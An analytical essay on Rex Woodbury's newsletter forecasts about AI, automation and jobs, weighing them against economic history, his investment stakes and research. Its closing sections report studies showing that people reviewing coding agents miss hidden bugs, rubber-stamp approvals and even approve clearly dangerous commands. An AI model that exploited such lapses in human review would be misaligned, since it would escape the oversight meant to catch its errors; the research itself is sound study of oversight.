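# Rex Woodbury's essays on AI, automation and the future of work

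## Rex Woodbury, his newsletter and his claims about work

Rex Woodbury is a New York venture capitalist who writes *Digital Native*, a weekly newsletter about technology and the people who use it. He also runs Daybreak, a small firm that invests in companies at or near their founding, many of which build products on artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2024, several of his essays have discussed how AI will affect paid work. He expects software to gradually take over much of it, but thinks that in the near term AI will mostly help workers get more done.

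Woodbury's background is in investing. The Fortune article *Rex Woodbury’s Daybreak Ventures unveils $33 million first fund* (Garfinkle, 2025) traces his career from TPG Growth, an investor in expanding companies, to the venture firm Index Ventures. There he worked on investments in Persona, which verifies people's identities online, and Flagship, a retail platform for online creators. He started the newsletter in 2020 and Daybreak in September 2023. By his own count, the newsletter had 60,000 weekly readers in spring 2024 and 70,000 a year later, and in July 2026 he still gave the figure as "70,000+".

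Woodbury tells new subscribers that the newsletter is about "how people and technology intersect". In 2026 he wrote about work, but also about consumer health, software design, viral marketing and a robot in training for the 2028 Olympics. The essays are short and chatty, and they rely on analogies, charts and products he knows. His essays on work contain no original research into jobs or wages.

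### Terms

In *The "Egg Theory" of AI Agents*, Woodbury (2024) used the example of paying a month's invoices, which is convenient for explaining the vocabulary. Suppose a small firm receives 1,000 invoices in May, and two clerks check each one against an order and pay it.

An AI agent is software that carries out a task of several steps on a person's behalf, with little or no step-by-step instruction. For example, a business owner asks an agent to pay the May invoices, and it opens the files, matches them to orders, sets duplicates aside and sends the money. A copilot is an AI tool that assists a worker who still directs the task and decides the result. A clerk opens an invoice, the copilot fills in the supplier and the amount and flags a likely duplicate from April, and the clerk decides whether to pay. In practice, some tools combine features of both. For this task, Woodbury prefers an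 agent that prepares all the payments and then waits for the owner's approval before releasing them.

Augmentation is using AI to help a worker do more while the worker keeps the task, as when clerks handle invoices faster. Automation is using AI to do a task in place of a worker, as when a firm pays its invoices without a clerk. Displacement is the loss of a job, or of demand for a skill, because a machine now does the work.

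Whether augmentation or automation eliminates jobs depends on how much other work the firm wants done. If a copilot doubles the speed of two clerks who share 1,000 invoices, one of them can process the whole batch, and the firm may dismiss the other or not replace her when she leaves. If an agent takes over the invoices instead, the firm could still employ both clerks to chase late payers. A forecast that augmentation will come first therefore implies little about employment without a forecast about demand, which Woodbury makes for engineers and for lawyers.

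### The essays on work

Woodbury wrote the first seven of these pieces, and his business partner wrote the eighth.

- Spring 2024: *The "Egg Theory" of AI Agents* sets out the egg theory, Woodbury's claim that people prefer AI products that leave them a small part of the work, as cake mixes sold better once the cook added an egg.
- By 11 September 2024, when the blogger sippey (2024), in *rex woodbury on the egg theory*, quoted it: *The Egg Theory, Applied* (2024) extends the idea to shopping, fertility care and marketing experiments.
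- April 2025: *The Third Workforce* divides the history of work into analog, digital and agentic phases and asks what payroll, tax and identity systems AI agents will need.
- January 2026: *The Year of Invisible AI* presents a product for companies' in-house lawyers and predicts that automating legal work will probably enlarge legal departments.
- 13 February 2026: *5,127 Layers* (2026) separates what AI can do from what organisations actually have it do, and forecasts slower hiring without mass layoffs.
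- 11 March 2026: *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?* (2026) compares hostility to AI with earlier reactions against new technology and calls for the retraining of workers.
- 6 May 2026: *The Work of Knowledge in the Age of AI Reproduction* (2026) argues that AI makes the products of expertise cheap while trusted names gain in value.
- 22 July 2026: *The Post-Agentic Founder* (2026), which Jared Newman wrote for Daybreak's investors and Woodbury published with an introduction, describes the kinds of founder who gain as AI models improve.

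On 10 August 2026, Newman's piece was still the newest item in the newsletter's archive (Woodbury, 2026). It is about people who start companies and has little to do with employees. In his introduction, Woodbury presents its ideas as ones the firm had been discussing, "some half-formed and all still-evolving", so the piece is better evidence of Daybreak's thinking than of his own settled view. The essays of February, March and May 2026 are a better guide to that view.

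### What Woodbury claims

Woodbury argues that AI will slowly take over much of the work people are now paid to do, and that it will augment workers before it automates their jobs. He also thinks the workers who lose out deserve acknowledgement and retraining.

Woodbury wrote in *5,127 Layers* that "AI will eat labor, but not all at once." By labour he seems to mean tasks more than jobs. He wrote in the same essay that the days of humans writing code may be over, but that he expects demand for engineers to rise because more companies will need people to direct the agents that write it. A year earlier, in *The Third Workforce*, he wrote that automation had moved from single tasks to whole workflows and then to decisions.

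Woodbury's argument that change will be slow rests on the delay between AI being able to do a task and organisations using it for that task. He attributes the delay to regulation, organisational bloat and habit. The closest he comes to a timetable draws on the economist Carlota Perez, who describes technological change in cycles of about fifty years. He thinks the first phase of the AI cycle began with the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and should last about a decade, which would put its end around 2032. This estimate is for AI as a whole, and he gives no date for its effect on jobs.

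Woodbury has also predicted faster change. In April 2025 he wrote that most AI tools still had a human in control, but that this "will change quickly" and the entire economy of work was about to change. In March 2026, a month after *5,127 Layers*, he wrote that adoption was coming "rapidly". His slower and faster predictions can both be right if the tools change within a few years and the workplaces around them change over decades. Woodbury does not spell out that distinction, so almost any pace of change will fit something he has written.

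Woodbury gives two reasons for his claim that augmentation comes first. His 2024 essays argue that customers like to feel in control and will reject a product that leaves them nothing to do. *5,127 Layers* argues that most workers will need a nudge toward AI tools and training in how to use them, so even the gains in output per worker will take time. Neither obstacle is permanent. Employers can learn to introduce the tools, and Woodbury already expected in *The Egg Theory, Applied* that people would give up more of their involvement as they grew comfortable with agents. In his account, augmentation is a stage on the way to automation, and the practical question is how long it will last.

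Woodbury says little about the people who lose out to AI. In March 2026 he wrote that founders and investors like to cite data showing that AI will create more jobs than it destroys, but that this "doesn't matter to someone losing their job". He said the proper response is to acknowledge the shock and then press for money and programmes to retrain people. In the May essay he granted that when AI can do in seconds what a worker spent a career learning, many people gain but that worker does not. His call for retraining is thin as policy. It is the fourth of five suggestions for repairing AI's public image, and he does not specify a programme, an amount or a source of funding. It also addresses only part of his worry. In *5,127 Layers* he feared mass layoffs less than a boom in capital markets while salaried and hourly workers struggled, and retraining does not obviously help someone who still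 has a job but is falling behind shareholders.

### Daybreak and Woodbury's financial interest

A venture fund is a pool of money that buys shares in young private companies. It makes its return years later, if a larger firm buys one of those companies or the company lists on a stock exchange. Nearly all the money comes from limited partners, outside investors who leave the choice of companies to the venture firm that runs the fund. They may be pension funds, endowments, wealthy families or other investment firms. Garfinkle named Screendoor, Spheres, Atacama Ventures and Reference Capital among Daybreak's limited partners. Limited partners pay in as the firm calls for the money. The firm charges them a management fee and, by industry custom, keeps about a fifth of any profit.

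In *Daybreak*, a progress report of September 2025, Woodbury used an invented fund to show how an early investor can profit even though most of the investments fail. The fund puts $1 million into each of 30 companies and gets 10% of each, which later investors dilute to 5% by the time of a sale. Twenty-two of the companies return nothing. The fund still makes 6.3 times its money, about half of it from a single company; without that company, the multiple drops to 3.4. If the companies had been four times as expensive when the fund bought in, each $1 million would have bought a quarter of the stake, and the fund would have made only 1.6 times its money. An investor of this kind therefore has to meet the rare exceptional founder early, while the shares are cheap.

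Woodbury says openly that the newsletter helps with that. Garfinkle reports that Woodbury considers himself primarily an investor who also writes. In the September 2025 report, he called venture capital a sales job and said a weekly essay reminds 70,000 people of Daybreak and the themes that interest him. Two of the firm's investments that year came directly from readers who had replied to an essay. One of them had replied to *The Third Workforce*, a forecast about AI agents at work, and the deal came within months of the essay.

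Daybreak's first fund, announced in March 2025, held $33 million and wrote cheques of $500,000 to $1 million. On 26 June 2026, Woodbury (2026) announced another $100 million in *Daybreak*, with $75 million for a second main fund and $25 million for a separate vehicle, Daybreak Meridian, which he called "opportunistic". Companies in the first fund apply AI to healthcare, law, insurance and restaurants, and in September 2025 about 70% of the portfolio leaned toward selling to other businesses. Woodbury owns a share of a supplier in several of the trades whose future he discusses.

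Some of the essays are about those suppliers. *The Year of Invisible AI* is a case study of Sandstone, which makes AI software for in-house lawyers. It appeared on the day Sandstone announced $10 million in funding led by the venture firm Sequoia, and it ends with a hiring notice and a founder's email address. Woodbury says in the essay that Daybreak has invested in Sandstone. Three of the examples in *The Egg Theory, Applied* are also Daybreak companies, which he identifies as his but does not name. The June 2026 announcement also lists Nourish among the companies he has both backed and written about. Nourish was the subject of a long essay on consumer health the month before.

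This matters most for his choice of cases. His evidence for Sandstone's effect on legal work is a lawyer's day he imagined, before and after the software, and he is a part-owner of the firm that sells it. Neither *The Year of Invisible AI* nor *The Egg Theory, Applied* includes a start-up that tried the recommended design and failed, although 22 of the 30 companies in Woodbury's own model of a fund fail. A product on its launch day can illustrate what he means by augmentation, but it is weak evidence that customers will keep wanting it or that the lawyers who use it will keep their jobs.

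Woodbury's stake in AI companies does not settle whether his forecasts are true, and it is hard to say which way it would bias them. Rapid automation would benefit a fund that owns AI companies, since employers spend far more on wages than on software, so his insistence on slow change seems to go against his financial interest. But slow change also suits his firm, Daybreak, which typically invests before a company has written any code and expects to work with the founder for a decade. It therefore needs markets that no company will have won by next year. A tool meant to help staff is also easier to sell to a nervous office than one meant to replace them.

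## Arguments from history: past machines, the Luddites and the price of knowledge

Woodbury relies on history for two of his main arguments about work. In a March 2026 essay he used it to explain why so many people dislike AI, and in a May 2026 essay to forecast which kinds of expertise will keep their price. Neither contains many figures, but historians and economists have studied several of the episodes he draws on, and their findings are often harsher than his.

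### Earlier fears and the present hostility

In *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, Woodbury starts with inventions that alarmed people. Socrates warned that writing would make people forgetful. The Swiss scientist Conrad Gessner thought the printing press would overload the mind, and a French statesman feared that newspapers would isolate readers who used to hear the news from the pulpit. Critics later blamed the phonograph for killing amateur music, cars for killing pedestrians and passengers, and television for shortening attention spans. Woodbury thinks some of them were right. He concedes that television probably did the harm they predicted, and he expects our children to be amazed that anyone drove a car. The technologies spread anyway, and he concludes that backlash is as predictable as progress.

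Woodbury thinks the hostility to AI goes further than this, for five reasons. AI arrived after technology companies had lost the public's trust through a decade of scandals. It arrived when Americans felt gloomy about the economy, so they hear "copilot" and think of layoffs. It threatens creative workers, who shape public opinion. It is synthetic at a time when vinyl records and film cameras are in fashion. Finally, it threatens people's sense of who they are, which he calls the murkiest of the five and probably the most important.

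Woodbury's evidence for the public mood is a handful of comments from a TikTok video. He says angry commenters tend to be knowledge workers, at the top of the educational and economic pyramid. Polls confirm the anger, but they suggest worry extends well beyond this group. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here*, from May 2026, cites a Gallup survey in which only 18% of people aged 14 to 29 felt hopeful about AI. In an Economist/YouGov poll, over 70% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, including 68% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats. Worry is weaker abroad. In Stanford data from 2025, 59% of respondents worldwide expected AI to do more good than harm, up from 55% a year earlier.

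In a 2026 essay with the same title as Woodbury's, the economist Paul Krugman disputes the idea that people always object to new technology. A 1999 Pew Research Center survey found very positive attitudes to computers and the internet. In 2015, 71% of Americans told Pew that technology companies had a positive effect on the country, and only 17% said negative. Woodbury's list of critics does not refute this, because it shows only that somebody objected to each invention. Woodbury also recalls that everyone wanted to work at Google in the early 2010s, which fits Krugman's account better.

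Woodbury and Krugman both blame lost trust and fear of job losses. Krugman holds the AI companies responsible for much of that fear. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment as high as 20% within one to five years. Krugman thinks AI executives made such forecasts partly to impress investors and partly to frighten businesses into buying. He also points to three causes that are not among Woodbury's five: employers who require staff to use AI, data centres (57% of Americans would oppose one in their neighbourhood and 14% would support it), and the concentration of wealth among the technology's owners.

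The remedy depends on what people object to. Woodbury, who invests in AI companies, treats hostility to AI mainly as an image problem. He suggests talking more about cancer detection and featuring farmers, accountants and home health aides in advertisements instead of venture capitalists. Some of Daybreak's companies have quietly switched their web addresses from ".ai" to ".com". If people object to being made to use AI tools and to having a data centre nearby, better advertising will do little to address their concerns.

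Woodbury also writes that "Technology always wins!", but his list includes only technologies that succeeded. Resistance can at least slow a technology down. Axios reports that developers cancelled a record number of data centres in the first quarter of 2026 amid local opposition. This supports his forecast of slow change, though he attributes the slowness mostly to what happens inside organisations.

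### The Luddites and work that people take pride in

Woodbury ranks kinds of work using Maslow's hierarchy, which orders human needs from food and safety at the bottom to self-fulfilment at the top. He writes that the steam engine and the assembly line replaced physical labour, which he equates with survival, and that early software replaced clerical tasks. AI does the writing, drawing, coding and legal work on which people build an identity. It therefore threatens the most privileged workers, which he says "inverts the history of technology".

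The pyramid doesn't suit this argument well, since one job can meet needs at every level. A programmer may be proud of her code and also need the job to pay the rent. The history is doubtful too, and the best counterexample is the Luddites, whom Woodbury himself mentions as people who lost out to progress. Many of these English textile workers, who broke machines in the 1810s, were skilled craftsmen defending a trade.

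According to Binfield's *Writings of the Luddites* (2004), stocking knitters in Nottinghamshire objected to wide frames, whose cheap material was cut and sewn into poor stockings, and to employers who hired people without the legally required seven-year apprenticeship. In Yorkshire the most active Luddites were croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds. The shearing frame let less experienced workers do the job, though not as well. The machines lowered wages, and the inferior goods damaged the trade's reputation. The University of Cambridge (2012) reported research by Richard Jones, who calls the Luddites "elite craftspeople" and estimates there were no more than a couple of thousand, in an industry that employed a million. Their position resembles that of the graphic designer Woodbury describes, who sees Midjourney, an image generator,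 do her work in seconds.

The Luddites were protesting more than machines. Binfield thinks high food prices and the loss of export markets during the war with Napoleon mattered more than the machines, which were the easiest target. Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, finds that British machine breakers mostly opposed what machinery did to labour, and that some smashed equipment just to pressure an employer. Woodbury is fair to them on this point, supposing they knew the machines would benefit society eventually but make their own lives worse.

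Not all the textile workers who lost work were craftsmen of this sort. Hand-loom weaving was easy to learn, according to Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024). But weavers worked at home and set their own hours, and most kept weaving by hand even after factory pay overtook theirs. Some historians attribute this to pride in their independence. Acemoglu and Johnson accept that as part of the explanation and add that there was little other work.

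In *Beyond Job Displacement*, the economists Autor and Thompson reject the idea that automation used to start with low-skilled work and move up. Wheelwrights, tailors and clockmakers spent decades mastering trades that industry then made nearly worthless. Autor and Thompson think AI is new in how it acquires skills. Programmers once had to spell out every step of a task, so software could not do things that people can do but cannot explain, such as recognising a friend in a baby photograph. Modern AI learns such things from examples. This is a better argument for Woodbury's conclusion than the one he gives. Much professional work was safe from automation because nobody could write down the rules for it, and that protection is now much weaker.

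### How long the losses lasted

Woodbury expects AI to raise demand for skilled workers before it takes over their work, and something similar happened in the cotton industry. From the 1770s, machines made yarn cheap and plentiful, which increased demand for weavers. Their earnings rose, and the two decades to 1800 became known as their golden age. Allen (2018), in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom*, argues that those high earnings helped end this period. The more a weaver earned, the more an employer could save by replacing him with a machine, so even a crude power loom was worth developing. The same incentive applies to any well-paid occupation that AI makes busier for a while.

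Acemoglu and Johnson report that a hand-loom weaver earned about 240 old pence a week in 1806, twice as much as a cotton factory worker. The weaver's pay fell to 99 pence by 1820 and 75 by 1830, while factory pay stayed near 120 until at least 1820. Weavers' real earnings fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820, to about a quarter of their golden-age level. The number of weavers grew from 184,000 to 240,000 over those years, so a count of jobs would not have shown the harm to them.

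The losses lasted for most of a working life. *The Condition of England and the Standard of Living*, a study of cotton workers in north-west England, including hand-loom weavers, finds that living standards across the industry improved only in the 1840s. A weaver aged 20 in 1806 would have been at least 54 by then.

Historians disagree more about workers in general, mainly because they disagree about prices. Acemoglu and Johnson prefer a price index under which real wages across the economy barely rose until the 1830s, though they acknowledge that a rival index shows faster growth. Estimates of real wage growth between 1770 and 1833 range from 8% to 40%, and even the highest is equivalent to only about half a percent a year.

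Hand spinners may have fared worse than weavers. The historian Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that spinning employed about 700,000 people around 1770, or 8% of the British population, nearly all of them women. By 1851 less than 1% of the population worked in the factory jobs that the new machines directly created, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Schneider also used an official 1834 survey in which 34% of 1,563 parishes reported little or irregular work for women and another 14% reported none.

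Those answers describe the work available in each parish, so Schneider cannot calculate an unemployment rate from them, and he does not claim one. He also says the case is unusual, because spinning employed so many people and its productivity rose more than a hundredfold. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, among others, doubts that technology has ever caused mass long-term unemployment. Schneider's evidence seriously challenges that view, at least for women in the countryside.

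### Retraining and the person who loses the job

This record supports Woodbury's remark that data on future jobs do not matter to "someone losing their job". Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, cite a study of British bootmaking in the nineteenth century. Mechanisation eliminated about 150,000 jobs and created 142,000, but the old bootmakers did not move into the new jobs. In the United States in the early twentieth century, automatic switching also pushed telephone operators into worse-paid work or out of the labour market.

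Retraining is meant to solve this problem, but its record is weak. Schneider and Vipond note that policy discussions about automation focus on retraining, and that even MIT researchers who favour it acknowledge that it has had relatively little success. It is also hard to know whom to retrain. Autor and Thompson warn that a government could retrain workers "exposed" to AI whose wages AI was about to raise.

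Autor and Thompson report better results for wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when someone loses a job and takes another at lower pay. An American programme for workers displaced by foreign trade covered half the gap for a limited period, such as two years. Eligible workers found jobs about three months sooner than comparable workers and earned roughly $18,000 more over four years, not counting the payments themselves. The programme paid for itself through extra taxes and lower unemployment benefits. But the gain came mostly from shorter unemployment, and participants did not get back to better jobs any faster. Autor and Thompson still want training to help with that, with more use of simulators and other ways of learning on the job.

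The retraining that Woodbury wants to fund therefore has a weaker record than wage insurance. Wage insurance would do more for the worker he describes, whose skill has lost its market value and who will probably have to accept lower pay.

### Cheap copies of expert work

Woodbury's May 2026 essay, *The Work of Knowledge in the Age of AI Reproduction*, adapts an argument that the German critic Walter Benjamin made in 1935. Benjamin wrote that an original artwork has an "aura" because it is unique and exists in one place. A poster of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* lacks that aura. Reproduction brings art to people who will never visit the museum, but Benjamin thought it also took away some of art's soul.

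Woodbury applies this to knowledge. He writes that for most of the past century anyone could buy a cheap poster of a painting, but a slide deck as good as those from the consulting firm McKinsey cost at least a million dollars. He thinks he could now make one in an afternoon with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He adds that only the output has become cheap, and that a person still has to judge whom to show the deck to and which slide should come first.

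He then compares the market for knowledge to the market for art. Millions of people now make a living from cheap art online and a Leonardo sold for $450 million, but artists in between lost ground. He expects knowledge to split the same way, into a large supply of cheap expert work and a few trusted names. He thinks McKinsey, Goldman Sachs and the auditor PwC will be fine because their clients pay for a firm that will put its name to the work and answer for mistakes. A prescription still needs a doctor's signature for a similar reason.

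Woodbury writes that a prompt now compresses a junior analyst's three years of training, which is good for most people but perhaps not for the analyst. He also counts among the losers people who spent their careers learning to read X-rays, assess property loans or draft merger contracts. He does not ask how people will develop the judgment that is still needed. Consultants learn which slide to lead with partly by making many slides, so a firm that stops hiring juniors will eventually run short of partners.

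The art market is also weak evidence for the forecast. Woodbury gives a few auction prices but no figures on what artists in the middle earned before or after mass reproduction. A Leonardo is expensive because nobody can make another, whereas McKinsey can hire more consultants and take on more clients.

Autor and Thompson use data to study the same question. They divide the tasks in a job into expert ones, which need special training, and inexpert ones, which most workers could do. If a machine takes over the inexpert tasks, the remaining work is harder, fewer people qualify for it, and pay rises. If it takes over the expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work, and pay falls. Over about forty years, computers took over much of the filing and arithmetic done by accounting clerks, whose wages rose by 39% while their numbers fell by 32%. Computers also took over the skilled parts of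 inventory clerks' work, pricing and tracking, and those clerks' wages fell by 13% while their numbers grew by 175%.

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018. They judged how expert each task was by how specialised the words in its description were. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation (a large shift relative to the usual spread), wages rose by 18%.

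The two accounts largely agree on junior staff. Autor and Thompson expect coding tools to relieve senior engineers of routine work and raise their pay, while taking over the basic programming that made juniors worth hiring. They think entry-level pay will fall but the number of entry-level jobs could grow as people with less technical skill enter the field. They also expect apprenticeships, residencies and simulators to replace some of the experience that junior jobs used to provide. The predictions come from a model fitted to data that end in 2018, so they are reasoned guesses about AI.

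Autor and Thompson disagree with Woodbury about jobs in the middle and at the top. Accounting clerks don't have a prestigious profession, but those who remained in it did well. Doctors have the credentials Woodbury's argument calls for, yet Autor and Thompson think their pay may fall if AI lets nurses diagnose complex conditions. Whether it does depends largely on whether the law keeps requiring a doctor's signature. Woodbury partly concedes this when he says that AI agents may one day carry malpractice insurance.

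### What half a degree is worth

Woodbury uses the sheepskin effect, the extra pay that comes from completing a degree, to argue that credentials matter more than skills. He says someone who leaves Stanford after seven of eight semesters has learned seven-eighths of the skills and might expect seven-eighths of a graduate's income. He says studies show the figure is 50%, but he does not name them.

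The claim's arithmetic also overlooks what people earn without going to university. Suppose a school-leaver earns $50,000 and a Stanford graduate $100,000, so the degree premium is $50,000. If each of the eight semesters added an equal share of the premium, a student who left after seven would earn $93,750. If she got only half the premium, she would earn $75,000, and the last semester would add as much as the first seven together. But if she got half the graduate's *income*, as Woodbury writes, she would earn $50,000, the same as the school-leaver. A strong sheepskin effect is compatible with $75,000, but $50,000 would mean that employers placed no value on nearly four years of study.

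Even a large gap would not be due entirely to signalling, since people who leave just before the end may have been ill, short of money or failing. Skill also affects pay independently of credentials. Autor and Thompson find that occupations requiring one standard deviation more expertise pay 16% to 31% more, even among workers with the same level of education. Woodbury's conclusion that signals gain value as skills get cheaper depends on what a degree signals. A degree that mainly signals an ability to write reports will lose value as reports get cheaper, unless employers read it as a sign of something else, such as persistence or trustworthiness.

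### Growth, factories and the choice of precedent

Two earlier essays make larger comparisons. In *The Third Workforce*, Woodbury uses a table from a 1998 paper by the economist Bradford DeLong. A thousand years ago the world economy took 400 years to double. It doubled in 40 years between 1860 and 1900, and for almost a century it has doubled about every 20 years. Woodbury calls this last period a stagnation and thinks AI may end it. But the three annual growth rates are about 0.2%, 1.7% and 3.5%, so growth in the last period is the fastest of the three, though it has stopped accelerating. The totals also include population growth, and they do not measure wages. Cotton grew from about 1% of the British economy in the early 1780s to 7% or 8% by 1811–13, and by then weavers' pay was already falling.

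Digital Native's *Weapons of Mass Production*, a spring 2024 essay, compares AI with the Industrial Revolution. The essay argues that the internet made digital goods easy to distribute and AI now makes them easy to produce. It likens the transformer, the design behind most current AI models, to the steam engine. Woodbury expects more of everything, with lower average quality but masterpieces as good as before. He notes that seven people did the visual effects for the film *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, with some help from AI. Whether effects artists gain from this depends on how many more films get made, which the essay does not estimate.

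Woodbury also concludes that this revolution "will happen fast", because digital goods spread more easily than physical ones. The steam engine is an odd precedent for that, since by his own account it appeared in the early 1700s, and Schneider and Vipond note that water was still a major source of power for American factories at the end of the nineteenth century. The comparison fits the slower timetable he adopted in 2026 much better.

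Schneider and Vipond make a good case for using history. The effects of a machine on workers and their children take decades to appear, so only old examples are complete, and the first Industrial Revolution may be the only past change as large as the one AI's developers predict. We can learn from past cases that something is possible, such as falling pay in a booming industry, and how it happened, but not how likely it is to happen again. A writer who picks a different precedent can also reach the opposite forecast.

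The economist David Ricardo made that mistake when he looked at the cotton industry. In 1819 he told Parliament that machinery "did not lessen the demand for labour". According to Acemoglu and Johnson, he had probably formed his view during the weavers' golden age, when spinning machines seemed to create as much work as they destroyed. By 1821, with power looms spreading and weavers in distress, he had changed his mind and added a chapter to his main book to say so. The weavers' boom had also been easier to see than the losses of the women who had spun by hand, who left few records. Schneider published his count of these women two centuries later.

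## Arguments from products: copilots, agents and the worker's part

Woodbury relies heavily on examples of products to argue that AI will assist workers before it replaces them. The examples show what he means by augmentation, but they leave open whether the person who stays involved does anything useful.

### The first and last decisions

In *The "Egg Theory" of AI Agents*, Woodbury imagines asking a chatbot to book him a flight to Paris. He would rather it offered him three flights to choose from than bought a ticket itself, because it might not account for his dislike of overnight flights or his loyalty to Delta. Midjourney already works this way. He writes a prompt, gets four images and picks one. The person makes the first and last decisions, and the AI does what Woodbury calls the "messy middle".

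In *The Egg Theory, Applied*, Woodbury extends the idea to work, using products from companies Daybreak has backed. A fertility doctor might be alarmed if software told her to give a patient 20 mg more of a drug. He thinks she would respond better if it said that similar patients had benefited from more hormones and suggested she consider a higher dose. Another product is for growth managers, who run experiments to see which offers and prices bring in customers. The software would propose each test, and the manager would press a button to approve it.

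Woodbury admits that the person's contribution is sometimes unnecessary. The AI travel agent may know he will pay $30 more for a window seat, but he wants it to ask anyway because being asked keeps him happy. He also thinks AI could often do a better job without us. The egg theory therefore predicts which products people will like better than it predicts what will happen to jobs. A home baker both buys the cake mix and adds the egg, but a growth manager's employer buys her software and pays her salary, so the employer has less reason to pay for her feeling of involvement.

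### Cake mixes and IKEA boxes

Woodbury says that cake mixes that didn't require adding an egg sold poorly because they made baking too easy. The fact-checking site Snopes, drawing on a book by the food historian Laura Shapiro, finds little truth in this. Sales doubled between 1947 and 1953, but rose just 5% between 1956 and 1960. Ernest Dichter, who interviewed women for the food company General Mills, concluded that the mixes made them feel self-indulgent and suggested letting them add the eggs. But manufacturers had been arguing about eggs since the 1940s, and fresh ones made better cakes. General Mills chose fresh eggs, its rival Pillsbury kept dried eggs in the mix, and the two companies came to dominate the market.

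Shapiro thinks the guilt was real. She also says, in an interview for BackStory's *All In The Mix*, that the early mixes weren't very good, and she credits frosting for the turnaround. Advertisers and magazines told women that the cake was the least important part and that decorating it was the creative work. Decorating can take hours and changes the result. If Shapiro is right, the lesson may be to give people a substantial part of the work, which is harder to design than an approval button.

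Woodbury also cites as evidence the IKEA effect, people's tendency to value things more when they helped make them. He says people have paid up to 60% more for furniture they assembled. His likely source is *The IKEA Effect* (Norton, Mochon and Ariely, 2012), in which 52 students either assembled a plain storage box or received one ready-made. Each student then named the most they would pay, and bought the box at a randomly drawn price if that price was no higher than their bid. The bid did not set the price, so nobody gained by understating it. Builders bid $0.78 on average, 63% more than the $0.48 average for the others.

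In a second experiment, people who had folded an origami frog or crane bid $0.23 for it, while others bid $0.05 for the same object and $0.27 for one made by an expert. In a third, people bid twice as much for a Lego set they had built as for their partner's, but the gap was smaller and not statistically significant if they had taken their own set apart. Finally, people who had to stop two steps before finishing a storage box bid $0.59 for it, while those who finished bid $1.46.

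The last result gives some support to Woodbury's view that the person should complete the task. But Norton and colleagues used cheap objects and mostly students, and their builders did all or most of the assembly. None of the experiments tested a token contribution, such as approving someone else's work. The origami folders also thought their amateurish work was worth almost as much as an expert's, so a worker who feels she helped to make something with AI may judge it too kindly when she checks it.

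### Satisfaction, errors and responsibility

Woodbury conflates satisfaction, error-catching and responsibility as reasons for keeping a person involved. When a business owner approves the May invoices, she feels that she has not neglected her firm. She may also stop a payment to a fraudster, and everyone knows who authorised the money if something goes wrong. A single button can be meant to serve all three purposes. But Woodbury writes that people like "at least the semblance of control", and a semblance is enough only for satisfaction. The owner has to look at the bank details to catch the fraud.

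The fertility doctor is responsible for the dose however the software words its advice. A gentler suggestion may remind her that the decision is hers, but it doesn't help her judge whether 20 mg is right. For that, she would need to know who the similar patients were and what happened to them.

Responsibility is also of little value without time to check the work. The European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to detect and address anomalies. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal when reviewers keep receiving more material than they can handle. An owner who approves 1,000 invoices in one click is responsible for invoices they haven't reviewed.

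### How well people catch mistakes

Several recent studies have measured how carefully people check an agent's work, mostly in programming. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six small tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake but passed the automatic checks. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the mistake in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

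More skilled programmers fixed more of the hidden mistakes. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. An obvious failure seemed to make them more alert, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden mistakes in the task right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

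Experienced professionals take shortcuts as well. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. To save effort, developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which users of other AI tools similarly took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy.

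Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the test closest to Woodbury's approval button. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask the user's permission before each action by default. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use it and replaced one permission request per session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to justify asking users for fewer approvals.

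Anthropic's figures from ordinary use show a similar but less extreme pattern. Users approve 97% of permission requests, most of which are probably harmless, but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. People seem to exercise more judgment over what an agent should do than over a long series of small steps. This suggests that the first decision in Woodbury's design matters more than the final approval, at least when approving has become a habit.

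### Giving up involvement

Woodbury's expectation that people would hand over more with time has held up in programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Part of this increase may come from users changing a default they disliked, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting to begin with.

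Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, in which users intervene when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. This is plausible, since users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction. But people can interrupt only when they notice a problem, and those in Dissanayake's experiment missed most of the hidden mistakes.

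Woodbury describes customers who gradually give up control as they grow comfortable with automation, but a supplier can also speed up this shift by changing a setting. In August 2026 Anthropic made working without approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, with an automated check to block risky actions. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

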